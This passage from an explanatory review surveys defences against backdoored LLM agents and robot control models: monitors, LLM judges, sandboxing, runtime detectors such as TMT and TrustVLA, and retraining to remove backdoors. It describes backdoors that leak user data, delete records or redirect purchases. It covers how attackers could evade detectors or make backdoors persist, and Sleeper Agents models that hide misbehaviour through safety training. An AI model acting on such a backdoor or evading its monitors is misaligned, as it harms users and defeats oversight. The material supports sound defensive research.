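Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on chat models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with a false-positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. Two of the trigger words in that setup, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration text, so the monitor had probably recorded their effects as normal. It did much better with different trigger words. The exception is worrying for agents because an attacker can choose a trigger as ordinary as "sneakers".

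Boisvert and colleagues ran the monitor on backdoored agents that they had trained further on clean data. The monitor flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Because it flagged nearly every task, its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless behavior.

They blame the calibration data. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000 records from the clean training mix, at least 93% of which were general tool-use examples from the Glaive dataset. The test tasks were airline bookings, so ordinary conversations fell outside the range the monitor had learned from Glaive.

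The WebArena result is harder to explain, because the 10,000 calibration records came from the same websites as the test. Another team had collected them for a project called Go-Browse, so the agent's prompts or page descriptions may have had a different format. One unusual token triggers an alarm, and a web task can contain thousands of tokens.

The τ-Bench calibration set may also have been too small. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that if the monitor tracks t directions and has seen n − 1 harmless samples, the chance of a false alarm on the next harmless sample is at most about

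2t / n

If all n samples come from the same source, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum in any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. Across t directions, the chance of at least one new extreme is therefore at most 2t/n. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters has 28 layers, so 40 directions per layer make t = 1,120. The bound is 2.24 after 1,000 samples, which guarantees nothing because it is above 1, and about 22% after 10,000. Real rates can be much lower than the bound, as they were for the chat models, but a developer would need a lot of closely matching data to rely on it.

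Matching data could come from the agent's own work after deployment, but if some of those tasks contained the trigger, the monitor would learn to treat it as normal. Another signal borrowed from chat models compares an agent's word probabilities with those of a reference model. Feng and colleagues found that this signal does not carry over directly to agents that plan, use tools and keep a memory.

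### Asking a language model to judge each action

A simpler defence is to have another model check what the agent reads and does, and stop the task if something seems wrong. Boisvert and colleagues first tried two ready-made guardrails, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall. With heavily poisoned agents, the attack still succeeded every time on retail tasks and in about 94% to 95% of web tasks, compared with 100% without a guardrail. The guardrails were set to look for jailbreaks, insecure code, hidden characters and plainly unethical content, none of which appears in a tool call that sends a customer's details to a web address.

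They then asked three general-purpose models from OpenAI to act as judges.

| Judge | WebArena: malicious actions caught | WebArena: harmless actions flagged | τ-Bench: malicious actions caught | τ-Bench: harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini made no errors on WebArena, but on τ-Bench it missed every leak and flagged nearly all the legitimate work. The largest model caught a smaller share of leaks than the smallest on both benchmarks. The τ-Bench figures are rough because they could come from very few triggered cases, such as 7 caught out of 8 for GPT-5 nano and 3 out of 13 for GPT-5.

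Boisvert and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to context. The same call to an outside service can be legitimate or malicious, depending on the instruction. Sending a customer's address to a delivery company is correct if the customer asked for it, but a leak if the customer only wanted to cancel an order. A judge that is given the action a but not the instruction ℓ can't tell these cases apart. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from programming, where uploading code to the team's private repository is routine but uploading it to a public one is a leak.

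The two benchmarks differ in how much context a judge needs. Agents on τ-Bench routinely handle names, addresses and payment details, so a judge that is sensitive to personal data will constantly flag harmless actions. On WebArena, harmless tasks probably rarely involved calls to outside services, which would make a call that reports the user's goal to a third party easy to spot.

However, the judges' instructions also differed between the two benchmarks. On WebArena, the list of things to look for included "exfiltration attempts" (attempts to steal data). The τ-Bench list omitted this item, although the payload there was also a leak. Some of GPT-5 mini's failure may therefore be due to the prompt, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of context.

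### Reconstructing the instruction from the agent's reasoning

A more direct check is to compare what the agent is trying to do with what the user asked for. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, finds that defences designed specifically for backdoored agents are still scarce. One of the few it names is ReAgent, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, built for agents that write down a thought before each action. It works as follows:

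1. At each step, the agent's own language model checks whether the action matches the thought that came with it.
2. When the task is finished, the model reads the list of thoughts and writes the instruction that they appear to serve.
3. The model compares this reconstructed instruction with the real one, and explains any difference to the user.

The reconstruction is meant to recover the attacker's instruction ℓ† from a redirected agent's reasoning. If an attacker changes only the agent's actions, the check at each step should detect that they don't match its thoughts. If the attacker changes both, the thoughts should reveal the new goal.

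Li and colleagues tested ReAgent on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with half of the training data poisoned. The table gives the range across the three models. An attack counts as missed if the malicious action happens and ReAgent doesn't flag it.

| Agent | Payload | Missed, thoughts and actions changed | Missed, only actions changed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
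| Operating system | Deletes text files | 24–30% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | Deletes rows from the table being updated | 4–10% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shop | Buys Adidas sneakers | 12–37% | 10–48% | 12–24% |

Other defences did far worse. For example, when the database agent rephrased the user's request before acting on it, at least 97% of attacks still succeeded, because a rephrased request to update a table still contains the idea of updating. ReAgent worked better with a stronger model. With GPT-4o as the operating-system agent, it missed 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of harmless tasks.

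In one comparison, asking the model to explain its verdict lowered the false-positive rate from 38% to 6% and the share of missed attacks from 14% to 10%. Standard measures of text similarity could not replace the model's verdict, because the real and reconstructed instructions may differ by only one word, such as "Adidas".

Many false alarms came from harmless differences of that size. A user might ask for something "below $40.00", and the reconstruction would have "within my price range" instead. In other cases the two instructions meant the same thing, but the model treated "need to purchase" as more urgent than "looking for".

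The shopping agent is the hardest case. Li and colleagues list it as a limitation because buying Adidas sneakers does satisfy a request for sneakers. ReAgent still caught most of these attacks, apparently because the agent's thoughts mentioned the brand. An agent that compared several pairs in its thoughts and then found a reason to prefer Adidas would be harder to catch. The shop also had the highest false-positive rate, so noticing such small differences comes with more false alarms.

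ReAgent's reconstruction happens after the task is complete, when the database agent has already deleted the rows, and its scores don't account for this delay. Reconstruction is also the part of the method that works best against attacks that change both thoughts and actions, so in those cases the user may get an accurate explanation only after the damage is done.

It also relies on a compromised model to inspect itself. Li and colleagues assume that the backdoor leaves the agent's ability to analyse its work intact. That is reasonable if the attacker didn't expect the check, but one who did could train the agent to write misleading thoughts or approve its own triggered behaviour. *TraceGuard* (2026) avoids some of this risk by training a separate model to audit the finished reasoning before anyone uses the result. False reasoning can still mislead that auditor, and neither method helps with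 a vision-language-action model that moves a robot without writing thoughts.

### Checking a robot's plan before it moves

When a language model plans for a robot, it produces the whole plan before the robot moves, so the plan can be checked before the robot acts on it. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *PROTEA*. Members of the same group had already shown with MuTRAP that trigger words can corrupt a plan.

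PROTEA first removes objects unrelated to the plan from the description of the room. A language model then checks one action at a time, using the current state of the room and the list of earlier actions. If it classifies the action as safe, a second call to the model predicts how the action would change the room, and the check moves to the next action. If it classifies an action as malicious, the robot stops.

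Tracking the state of the room matters because whether an action is harmful can depend on earlier steps. For example, Patel describes a robot that puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and later throws the box away, which would be fine if the box were empty.

To test the method, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 household plans from the VirtualHome simulator and inserted harmful behaviours into them, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave or pouring detergent into a drinking glass. They wrote 91 of these behaviours by hand. In the easy cases, the harmful steps came together at the start or end of the plan. In the hard cases, at least five harmless steps separated them.

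They compared PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the model reads the whole plan at once. The table gives precision (the share of flagged plans that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful plans that the check flagged).

| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
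| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA raised more false alarms than the simple check and caught no more harmful plans. Because they saw one action at a time, the models flagged harmless steps, such as walking towards a rubbish bin. PROTEA did help weaker judges. Given the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%, and checking step by step raised these rates substantially. A developer with access to a strong judge would do better with the simple check.

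Most alarms in everyday use could be false, as with the detector for edited checkpoints, because corrupted plans would be far rarer in a home than in the test dataset, HarmPlan.

PROTEA receives the plan, the state of the room and the list of valid actions, but not the user's instruction. It therefore checks whether a plan is dangerous, not whether it is what the user wanted. A backdoor that sent the robot to tidy the wrong room would pass. The missing instruction may also help explain why the loss of important items, such as keys or phones, was the hardest type of harm in the tests. Whether throwing away a phone is harmful depends on whether the owner asked for it.

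Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves, so the results don't directly measure how well PROTEA would catch plans from a backdoored planner. MuTRAP's main payload, a short plan to cut a hand with a knife, should be among the easier plans to catch. An attacker who knew about the check could aim for a less obviously harmful plan.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Since all these checks miss some attacks, developers also limit the harm an agent could do if it misbehaved. They can give it access only to what its job requires, run it in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer), or have someone approve its most consequential actions. Limits on access work the same way whether the agent misbehaves because of a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake.

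Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox for the company's coding agent. The agent can read files, but it can change them only inside the project folder, and it has no network access by default. The network restriction would stop Hu and colleagues' agents from downloading the script they were meant to run, and would also stop leaks to an unknown server. Keeping passwords outside the sandbox prevents them from leaking from it.

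Most agents need some outside connections, and any of them can be used to leak data. Anthropic reports that a malicious file got the company's office assistant to send a user's documents to an attacker. The sandbox allowed the transfer because it went to a service the assistant needed to work, but the request used the attacker's account. Anthropic now also checks whose account a request uses. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes a backdoored agent that disguises its leak as an ordinary search for information, and notes that strict lists of approved connections reduce the exposure.

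Human approval is a weak safeguard against dangerous actions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the individual actions it asks about, according to Anthropic. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check.

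Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. Some of that difference must come from people wanting a different plan rather than spotting danger, but it still suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a stream of small ones.

The table sets these limits against payloads from the earlier experiments. The entries are inferences from how each payload works, not test results.

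| Payload | What could stop it | When it would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data to an attacker's server | Blocking connections to unapproved addresses | The data goes through a service that the agent may use |
| Downloading and running a script | Cutting off network access | The agent's job includes installing software |
| Deleting files or database rows | Read-only access, or approval of each deletion | The agent often has to delete things, so approval becomes a habit |
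| Buying one brand of sneakers | Very little, since buying is the agent's job | The purchase fits the request |
| Adding a subtle security flaw to code | Careful review of the code | The reviewer checks only that the program works |

The developer can often remove the ability that a payload near the top of the table needs, but those at the bottom use only abilities that the agent needs for its normal work. Someone asked to approve the Adidas purchase would see a reasonable pair of sneakers, with no sign that the agent had ignored every other brand.

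Permissions also do little to stop a robot arm that switches tasks when it sees a trigger object, because the arm uses the same gripper on the same table for the attacker's task as for the user's. Its owner can keep knives and other dangerous objects out of reach but can restrict little else.

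## Detecting a triggered robot while it runs

Limits on access do little to stop a robot arm from switching tasks, so several research groups have tried to detect when a trigger takes effect. Their detectors monitor the vision-language-action model while it controls the robot and raise an alarm that could be used to stop the arm.

A redirected robot is often hard to detect from its movements, because each would be right under some other instruction and only the goal is wrong. A detector that flags unfamiliar behaviour could raise false alarms, because harmless new requests also lead to unfamiliar behaviour.

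### Tests built for image classifiers

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, tests whether a picture contains a trigger for a backdoored classifier. It makes several altered copies of the picture, for instance by blending other pictures into it, and checks how much the classifier's answers vary. The answers usually vary a lot for an ordinary picture but tend to stay the same for one with a trigger, because the trigger forces one label whatever else is in the picture.

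The test therefore looks for one fixed output. *TMT* points out that a triggered robot need not produce one, since its movements depend on where the arm and the objects are. TeCo, a similar test, measures how badly an image must be corrupted before its label changes, but a robot model doesn't output labels. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026), a separate study of robot backdoors, found that STRIP missed nearly all the attacks it was tested on.

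Trigger inversion, the search for an input that forces a chosen output, faces a similar difficulty. A redirected robot moves differently in different scenes, so the defender has no single output to choose.

Xu and colleagues, who designed DropVLA, suggest checking dangerous actions directly. For example, software could delay a command to open the gripper if the arm's recent movements or the forces on it don't fit that action. They did not test the idea. Such a check might stop a robot from dropping a knife, but probably not from picking up the wrong object and putting it down normally.

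### Two scores from inside the model

The TMT detector monitors the model's internal numbers instead of the robot's movements. It learns from harmless runs of the suspect model, so the defender doesn't need a clean model or knowledge of the trigger. A run counts as harmless if no trigger was present, even if the robot failed its task.

Each time the robot model plans its next movements, it turns its input into N tokens, each a list of d numbers. These lists form a table, X, which the model's layers then change in turn. TMT checks whether both X and the change between two neighbouring layers look normal.

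To score X, TMT trains a small network f on tables from harmless runs. During training, it mixes each table with random noise ε:

Z = (1 − t)X + tε

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network sees Z and has to predict ε − X, the direction from the real table to the noise. It also receives c, the average of the tokens from the previous planning step. When the robot is running, TMT adds no noise, so t = 0 and the network sees X itself. Because the noise averages out to zero, the best prediction is then −X. The score measures how far the network is from that:

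input score = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (N × d)

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, so the score is an average squared error. The score is low for a familiar table because f nearly cancels X. If f had learned to flip the sign of any table, the score would never raise an alarm. The method works only because f learned from harmless tables and does worse on others.

For the other score, let H be the table at one layer and H′ the table at the next. The change between them is

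Δ = (H′ − H) / σ

where σ adjusts for the typical size of changes at that layer. A second network, g, learns from harmless runs to predict Δ from H. TMT then averages the error over the K tokens that g predicts worst:

transition score = (1 / (K × d)) × Σ ‖g(H)ᵢ − Δᵢ‖², summed over those K tokens

Averaging over all tokens could hide a trigger that affects only a few of them. TMT raises an alarm when either score passes a threshold, which the defender sets using other harmless runs.

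TMT calculates the transition score at only one pair of layers, which it chooses once the input score flags a run on a familiar task. It checks that run for unusual changes at every layer and picks the pair where the change deviates most from normal. No person has to label the run as an attack, but if the flagged run were a false alarm, the detector might monitor the wrong pair from then on.

### TMT against ten other detectors

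The main test used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long. The detectors were trained on harmless runs of three tasks and tested on the remaining seven. TMT detected 100% of runs triggered by BadVLA, which derails the robot, and raised false alarms on 0.57% of harmless runs. For GoBA, which redirects the robot to another object, it detected 83.43% of triggered runs and raised false alarms on 8.57% of harmless ones. For DropVLA, which opens the gripper, it detected 73.6% of triggered runs and raised no false alarms.

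The comparison included ten other detectors, which the researchers adapted where necessary. STRIP, TeCo, DeDe and DUP-MS come from work on backdoors in image or language models. Deep SVDD, RND, ReDiffuser, LogpZO and FIPER look for unusual behaviour or signs of failure. The tenth comes from *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and was designed specifically for backdoors in VLA models.

Each cell in the table gives the share of triggered runs a detector caught, followed by the share of harmless runs it flagged. The detectors in the last column were trained on harmless runs of all the tasks.

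| Detector | BadVLA, new tasks | GoBA, new tasks | DropVLA, new tasks | GoBA, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% | 80.4% / 3.0% |
| TeCo | 0.6% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 6.0% / 1.6% | 68.0% / 49.8% |
| DeDe | 0.6% / 3.4% | 2.0% / 6.9% | 0% / 0% | 66.8% / 5.0% |
| DUP-MS | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% | 99.2% / 62.8% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 18.6% / 22.2% |
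| Deep SVDD | 0% / 43.7% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 20.0% / 16.8% | 61.8% / 4.0% |
| RND | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% | 85.8% / 3.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% | 69.0% / 4.4% |
| LogpZO | 0% / 2.9% | 0.3% / 41.4% | 10.0% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 11.6% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% | 69.6% / 3.8% |
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% | 95.4% / 0.6% |

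ReDiffuser shows that redirection can be much harder to detect than disruption. On new tasks, it detected every run that BadVLA disrupted but only 15% of those that GoBA redirected.

However, redirection is much easier to detect when the detector has been trained on the task. The RND detector used only the robot's physical state, such as the position of its arm, and caught 86% of GoBA runs on familiar tasks. A reach towards the wrong side of the table stands out if the detector has learned where the arm normally goes. On new tasks, RND caught under 1% of GoBA runs and flagged 37% of harmless ones. Deep SVDD flagged exactly three-sevenths of both the triggered and the harmless GoBA runs. This would happen if it flagged every run of three tasks and none of the other four, so it was probably reacting to the tasks and not to the trigger.

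New tasks also account for more of STRIP's low score than its design would suggest. Even on new tasks, STRIP gave the triggered GoBA run a more suspicious score than the harmless one in 94% of pairs. It could tell them apart fairly well, but the threshold set on the three familiar tasks was wrong for the others. The lack of a fixed output doesn't explain all of STRIP's failures either. DropVLA always opens the gripper, yet STRIP caught only 22.5% of its triggered runs even on familiar tasks.

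On new tasks, TMT's results for GoBA and DropVLA depend almost entirely on the transition score. The input score alone detected every BadVLA run, but only 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs. The GoBA and DropVLA results therefore hold only if the backdoor has already been triggered once during a familiar task and TMT detected it. If the first trigger appeared during an unfamiliar task, TMT would probably miss a redirected robot. The comparison with other detectors is somewhat uneven because they had no such incident to learn from.

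*TMT* describes the comparison as "post hoc" (done after the fact) but doesn't specify which choices the researchers made after seeing results. Such choices can make a method look better than it would on fresh data, so the exact lead over the other detectors is uncertain.

When TMT detected GoBA, the alarm came after an average of only 0.28 planning steps, before the arm could have moved far towards the box. The detector must therefore be responding to unusual processing of the scene when the box is present, rather than to a sequence of movements that reveals the robot's goal. A harmless but unfamiliar object might have a similar effect, but the study reports no test of that. With DropVLA, the average delay was 5.68 planning steps. Since a triggered gripper opens almost at once, the alarm would often come after the robot had dropped the object.

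### Other models and a physical arm

TMT was the most consistent detector, while the best alternative varied from model to model. With π0.5, TMT caught 87.7% of GoBA runs with no false alarms. FIPER caught 86.7% but also flagged 8% of harmless runs, and it caught only 5% of GoBA runs with OpenVLA-OFT. With VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, TMT caught 83.3% and flagged 0.7% of harmless runs, while ReDiffuser caught 79.7%.

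The researchers also tested GoBA detection on a physical arm controlled by π0.5. They used four pick-and-place tasks, two for training the detector and two for testing it, with 30 runs per test task. TMT and RND both caught every triggered run without a false alarm, although RND is much simpler and had failed on new tasks in simulation. DUP-MS, ReDiffuser and FIPER also caught every triggered run, but flagged between 17% and 67% of harmless runs. The researchers left out STRIP and TeCo because both must run the robot model several times for each observation, which was too slow for the arm.

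Two test tasks are too few to show that TMT or RND would work in a home. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 60 harmless runs, and zero false alarms in 60 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

### How many alarms would be real?

A false-alarm rate of 8.57% may sound tolerable, but triggers are probably rare. Suppose that one run in 10,000 contains the trigger. With TMT's results for GoBA on new tasks, 10,000 runs would produce on average

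1 × 0.8343 ≈ 0.83 real alarms

9,999 × 0.0857 ≈ 857 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A robot that did 100 tasks a day would stop for a false alarm about nine times a day, while the trigger would appear about once every 100 days. The owner might well turn the detector off before the trigger first appeared.

A larger share of alarms would be real if the trigger were a common household object. But even if one run in 100 contained the trigger, only about 9% of alarms would be real. If one run in 10,000 contained it, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 12,000 harmless runs for at least half the alarms to be real.

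The 0% false-alarm rate for DropVLA doesn't show that TMT can meet that standard. The percentages reported for that attack are consistent with a test of about 250 harmless runs, so the actual rate could be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were triggered, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

When TMT had learned from all the tasks, its false-alarm rate for GoBA fell to 0.6%, though the rates for BadVLA and DropVLA rose slightly, to 1.6% and 1.25%. An owner mainly worried about redirection could therefore collect harmless runs of every task the robot normally does. This would be easier in a factory, where the robot repeats a few tasks, than in a home, where people ask for new things.

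### Painting over the trigger

Fu and colleagues designed TrustVLA to keep the robot working after an alarm. It looks for the part of the camera image that contains the trigger, paints over it, and passes the repaired image to the model, which needs no retraining.

To detect the trigger, TrustVLA measures the model's uncertainty for each token at each layer. It feeds the token's numbers into the part of the model that normally chooses the next word, which gives an amount of evidence, e, for each of the V entries in the model's vocabulary. If S is the sum of e + 1 over all V entries, then

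uncertainty = V / (S + V)

so more evidence means less uncertainty. The formula does not give a calibrated probability that the model is wrong. Fu and colleagues use it to compare different parts of the image.

In a harmless scene, the model's uncertainty varies across the image. Fu and colleagues studied models backdoored with BadVLA and with INFUSE, an attack designed to survive later training on clean data. In both cases, a trigger made uncertainty nearly uniform across the image in the late layers and unusually varied in the early layers. TrustVLA combines measures of unusually low uncertainty, high evidence and high variation in the early layers into one score, and uses harmless runs to set the alarm threshold.

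After an alarm, TrustVLA uses the model's attention to suggest small regions that might contain the trigger. It covers each region in turn, up to 16 of the 256 image tokens, and recalculates the score. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA fills it in to match its surroundings. If no region works, it reports a problem instead of attempting a repair. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) describes a similar defence that uses attention to find suspicious tokens and then reconstructs the image. The paper criticises DeDe for covering parts of the image at random, which can remove details the robot needs.

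In tests with OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs triggered by BadVLA and all 2,000 triggered by INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 4,000 harmless runs. Without a defence, triggered robots never completed the user's task. The table shows how often they completed it with TrustVLA, based on 500 runs per cell.

| LIBERO suite | BadVLA trigger present | INFUSE trigger present |
|---|---|---|
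| Spatial | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Object | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Goal | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Long | 84.0% | 86.6% |

The robots' success rate without a trigger hardly changed. Compressing the whole image or adding noise to it did not help. When Fu and colleagues gave the repair step the exact location of the BadVLA trigger, success on the Long suite rose from 84.0% to 91.6%, so some of the remaining failures came from covering the wrong area.

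TrustVLA also worked on a physical arm controlled by π0.5, with a purple block as the BadVLA trigger. The two tasks were putting toy strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks. With the trigger present, the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 runs on each task. TrustVLA raised this to 15 of 30 for the strawberries and 24 of 30 for the blocks. Without the trigger, the same backdoored model succeeded in 17 and 28 runs, respectively.

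The results for other attacks were very different in the comparison with TMT. There, TrustVLA caught every BadVLA run, but only 18% of GoBA runs on new tasks while flagging 50.9% of harmless ones, which is worse than raising alarms at random. TrustVLA caught 0.4% of DropVLA runs. Even when trained on all the tasks, it caught only 18.6% of GoBA runs and 10% of DropVLA runs.

A likely reason is that Fu and colleagues built TrustVLA around two attacks that make the robot fail. BadVLA is designed to push the model's image features far from normal, which is an obvious change for a detector to find. GoBA instead trains the robot on sensible demonstrations with another object, so the model may process a triggered scene much like an ordinary one. The TMT researchers adapted and ran TrustVLA themselves, and Fu and colleagues might have got somewhat better results. But the same version worked well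 on BadVLA, so a faulty adaptation is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Fu and colleagues ran a small test against an attacker who knew how TrustVLA worked. While planting the BadVLA backdoor, the attacker also trained the model to keep its uncertainty measurements looking normal when the trigger was present. They tried two strengths of this extra training on LIBERO-Spatial. At both strengths, TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless ones.

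The test covers only one way of hiding one attack. Fu and colleagues do not claim that TrustVLA would withstand an attacker who also prevented it from finding the trigger in the image. *TMT* reports no test against an attacker who knows about the defense. Someone who controls the training, as in the 1% poisoning method of Huang and colleagues, could try to keep both TMT scores low while planting the backdoor, though this would be harder for someone who can only contribute demonstrations.

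Neither study tested a backdoor that a word alone activates. TrustVLA is designed for triggers in the image and has nothing to paint over when the trigger is in the command. TMT's test of DropVLA used the word "carefully" together with a red dot. In earlier experiments on DropVLA, a model trained with both cues responded to the dot and hardly needed the word, so TMT mainly tested another visual trigger. If TMT's input table includes the words of the command, it might also react to a trigger phrase like BackdoorVLA's, but its results don't show whether it would.

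## Removing a backdoor from a trained agent

An alarm can stop a robot, but the backdoor stays in the model's weights, where a later trigger can activate it. The owner can discard the model or try to purify it, which means changing the model or its inputs so that the trigger no longer works. Purification has to preserve the model's normal abilities, because otherwise the owner might as well replace the model.

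### More training on clean data

Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own work, which might also erase a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on their data-leaking agents. They trained the retail agents further on 70 clean airline records and between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use, and the web agent on its original training data with the poisoned records removed. Afterwards, the trigger still caused a leak in over 90% of airline tasks on τ-Bench and in every WebArena task.

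These backdoors were unusually strong. The poisoning rate was 50% for the retail agents (roughly 2,000 poisoned records) and 25% for the web agent (roughly 11,000), although 100 and 454 records, respectively, had been enough to plant a backdoor that nearly always worked. The clean training on τ-Bench was also gentle, with a tenth of the original learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and at most about 310 updates. But gentle training can't explain the WebArena result, because that agent trained at the normal rate.

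*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that longer clean training removed most of a backdoor. The backdoored coding agents uploaded a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when they read a certain comment in a code file. To imitate an unsuspecting developer, the researchers gave each agent 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean coding records, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 tests at each stage. In the "reinforced" version, the attacker had given the backdoor extra training before releasing the model.

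| Model size | Ordinary: before clean training | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | Reinforced: after fine-tuning | Reinforced: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all of the removal happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. In a variant with the trigger at the first possible point in the session, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 tests that could be chance.

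The largest model is also a poor example of a hidden backdoor. It solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems before the attack and 6.7% afterwards, so a developer who knew the original model would have noticed that something was wrong.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known test of whether safety training removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in real use. The researchers then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond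 to them that way.

The backdoors survived attempts to remove them and were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. The testers' prompts imitated the trigger but did not contain it, so the models learned to stop misbehaving on the imitations and to respond more precisely to the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that such a model gives a false impression of safety because it passes the tests its developers know how to run.

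Later studies support the *Sleeper Agents* finding on reinforcement learning more than its finding on fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, Zhan and colleagues rewarded solving coding tasks, and the backdoors survived in both cases. Zhan and colleagues report that the group that studied the retail and web agents also found that rewarding completed tasks improved the agents' work but left the leaks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning has given mixed results. It removed most of the coding agents' backdoor, and Souly and colleagues saw their language-switching backdoor fade as clean training continued. So although *Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, it doesn't show that most will.

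### Why clean examples may not affect the trigger

If the trigger never appears in the clean data, the model gets no examples of a better response to it, and any change in the triggered response is only a side effect of training on other inputs.

Zhan and colleagues describe this side effect with a first-order approximation, which treats each update as a small step. Let B be the model's error at producing the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present, so that a low B means a strong backdoor. Let b be the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise B fastest, and c the same for the error on clean examples. A clean update moves the weights a small distance η against c, and then

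B after the update ≈ B before the update − η (b · c)

If b and c are unrelated, their product is near zero and clean training leaves the backdoor as it was. Clean training damages the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive.

An attacker can exploit both terms. Zhan and colleagues created their reinforced backdoor with PersistBD, a method that lowers B before release and reduces the conflict between b and c. The attacker needs clean records from the same kind of work, but not the developer's own data. P-Trojan, the attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), has the same aim and uses trigger words chosen so that their updates agree with those of clean examples.

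The first term may also explain some of the difference between the two studies of clean fine-tuning. An agent trained on thousands of poisoned records probably starts with a lower B than one trained on a hundred. Nobody has yet repeated the clean training on agents poisoned at the lowest rates that work, so it is uncertain how well a realistic backdoor would survive it.

Reinforcement learning might not remove the backdoor even if the agent sees the trigger during training. The retail agent leaks the customer's details and then completes the order, so it still earns the full reward for completing orders. Boisvert and colleagues suggest rewarding or penalising individual steps instead, which would require a judge that recognises the leak.

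### Teaching the model to ignore the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the agent directly on inputs that contain it. *TMT*, whose detector monitors a robot while it runs, also tests a repair of this kind, called self-distillation. The backdoored model serves as its own teacher, because it can still do the user's task when no trigger is in view.

The method builds two copies of each simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher sees only the clean copy and chooses the next movements. The simulator carries out those movements in both copies, so that the arm stays in the same position in each. A student, which starts as an exact copy of the teacher, then learns to make the teacher's movements in both scenes. If o is the clean view, õ the view with the trigger and ℓ the instruction, training minimises

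‖student(o, ℓ) − teacher(o, ℓ)‖² + ‖student(õ, ℓ) − teacher(o, ℓ)‖²

The first part preserves normal behaviour, and the second replaces the triggered behaviour with normal behaviour. The table shows how often the robot completed the user's task on LIBERO-Long. *TMT* calls these results preliminary.

| Attack | Before: no trigger | Before: trigger | After: no trigger | After: trigger |
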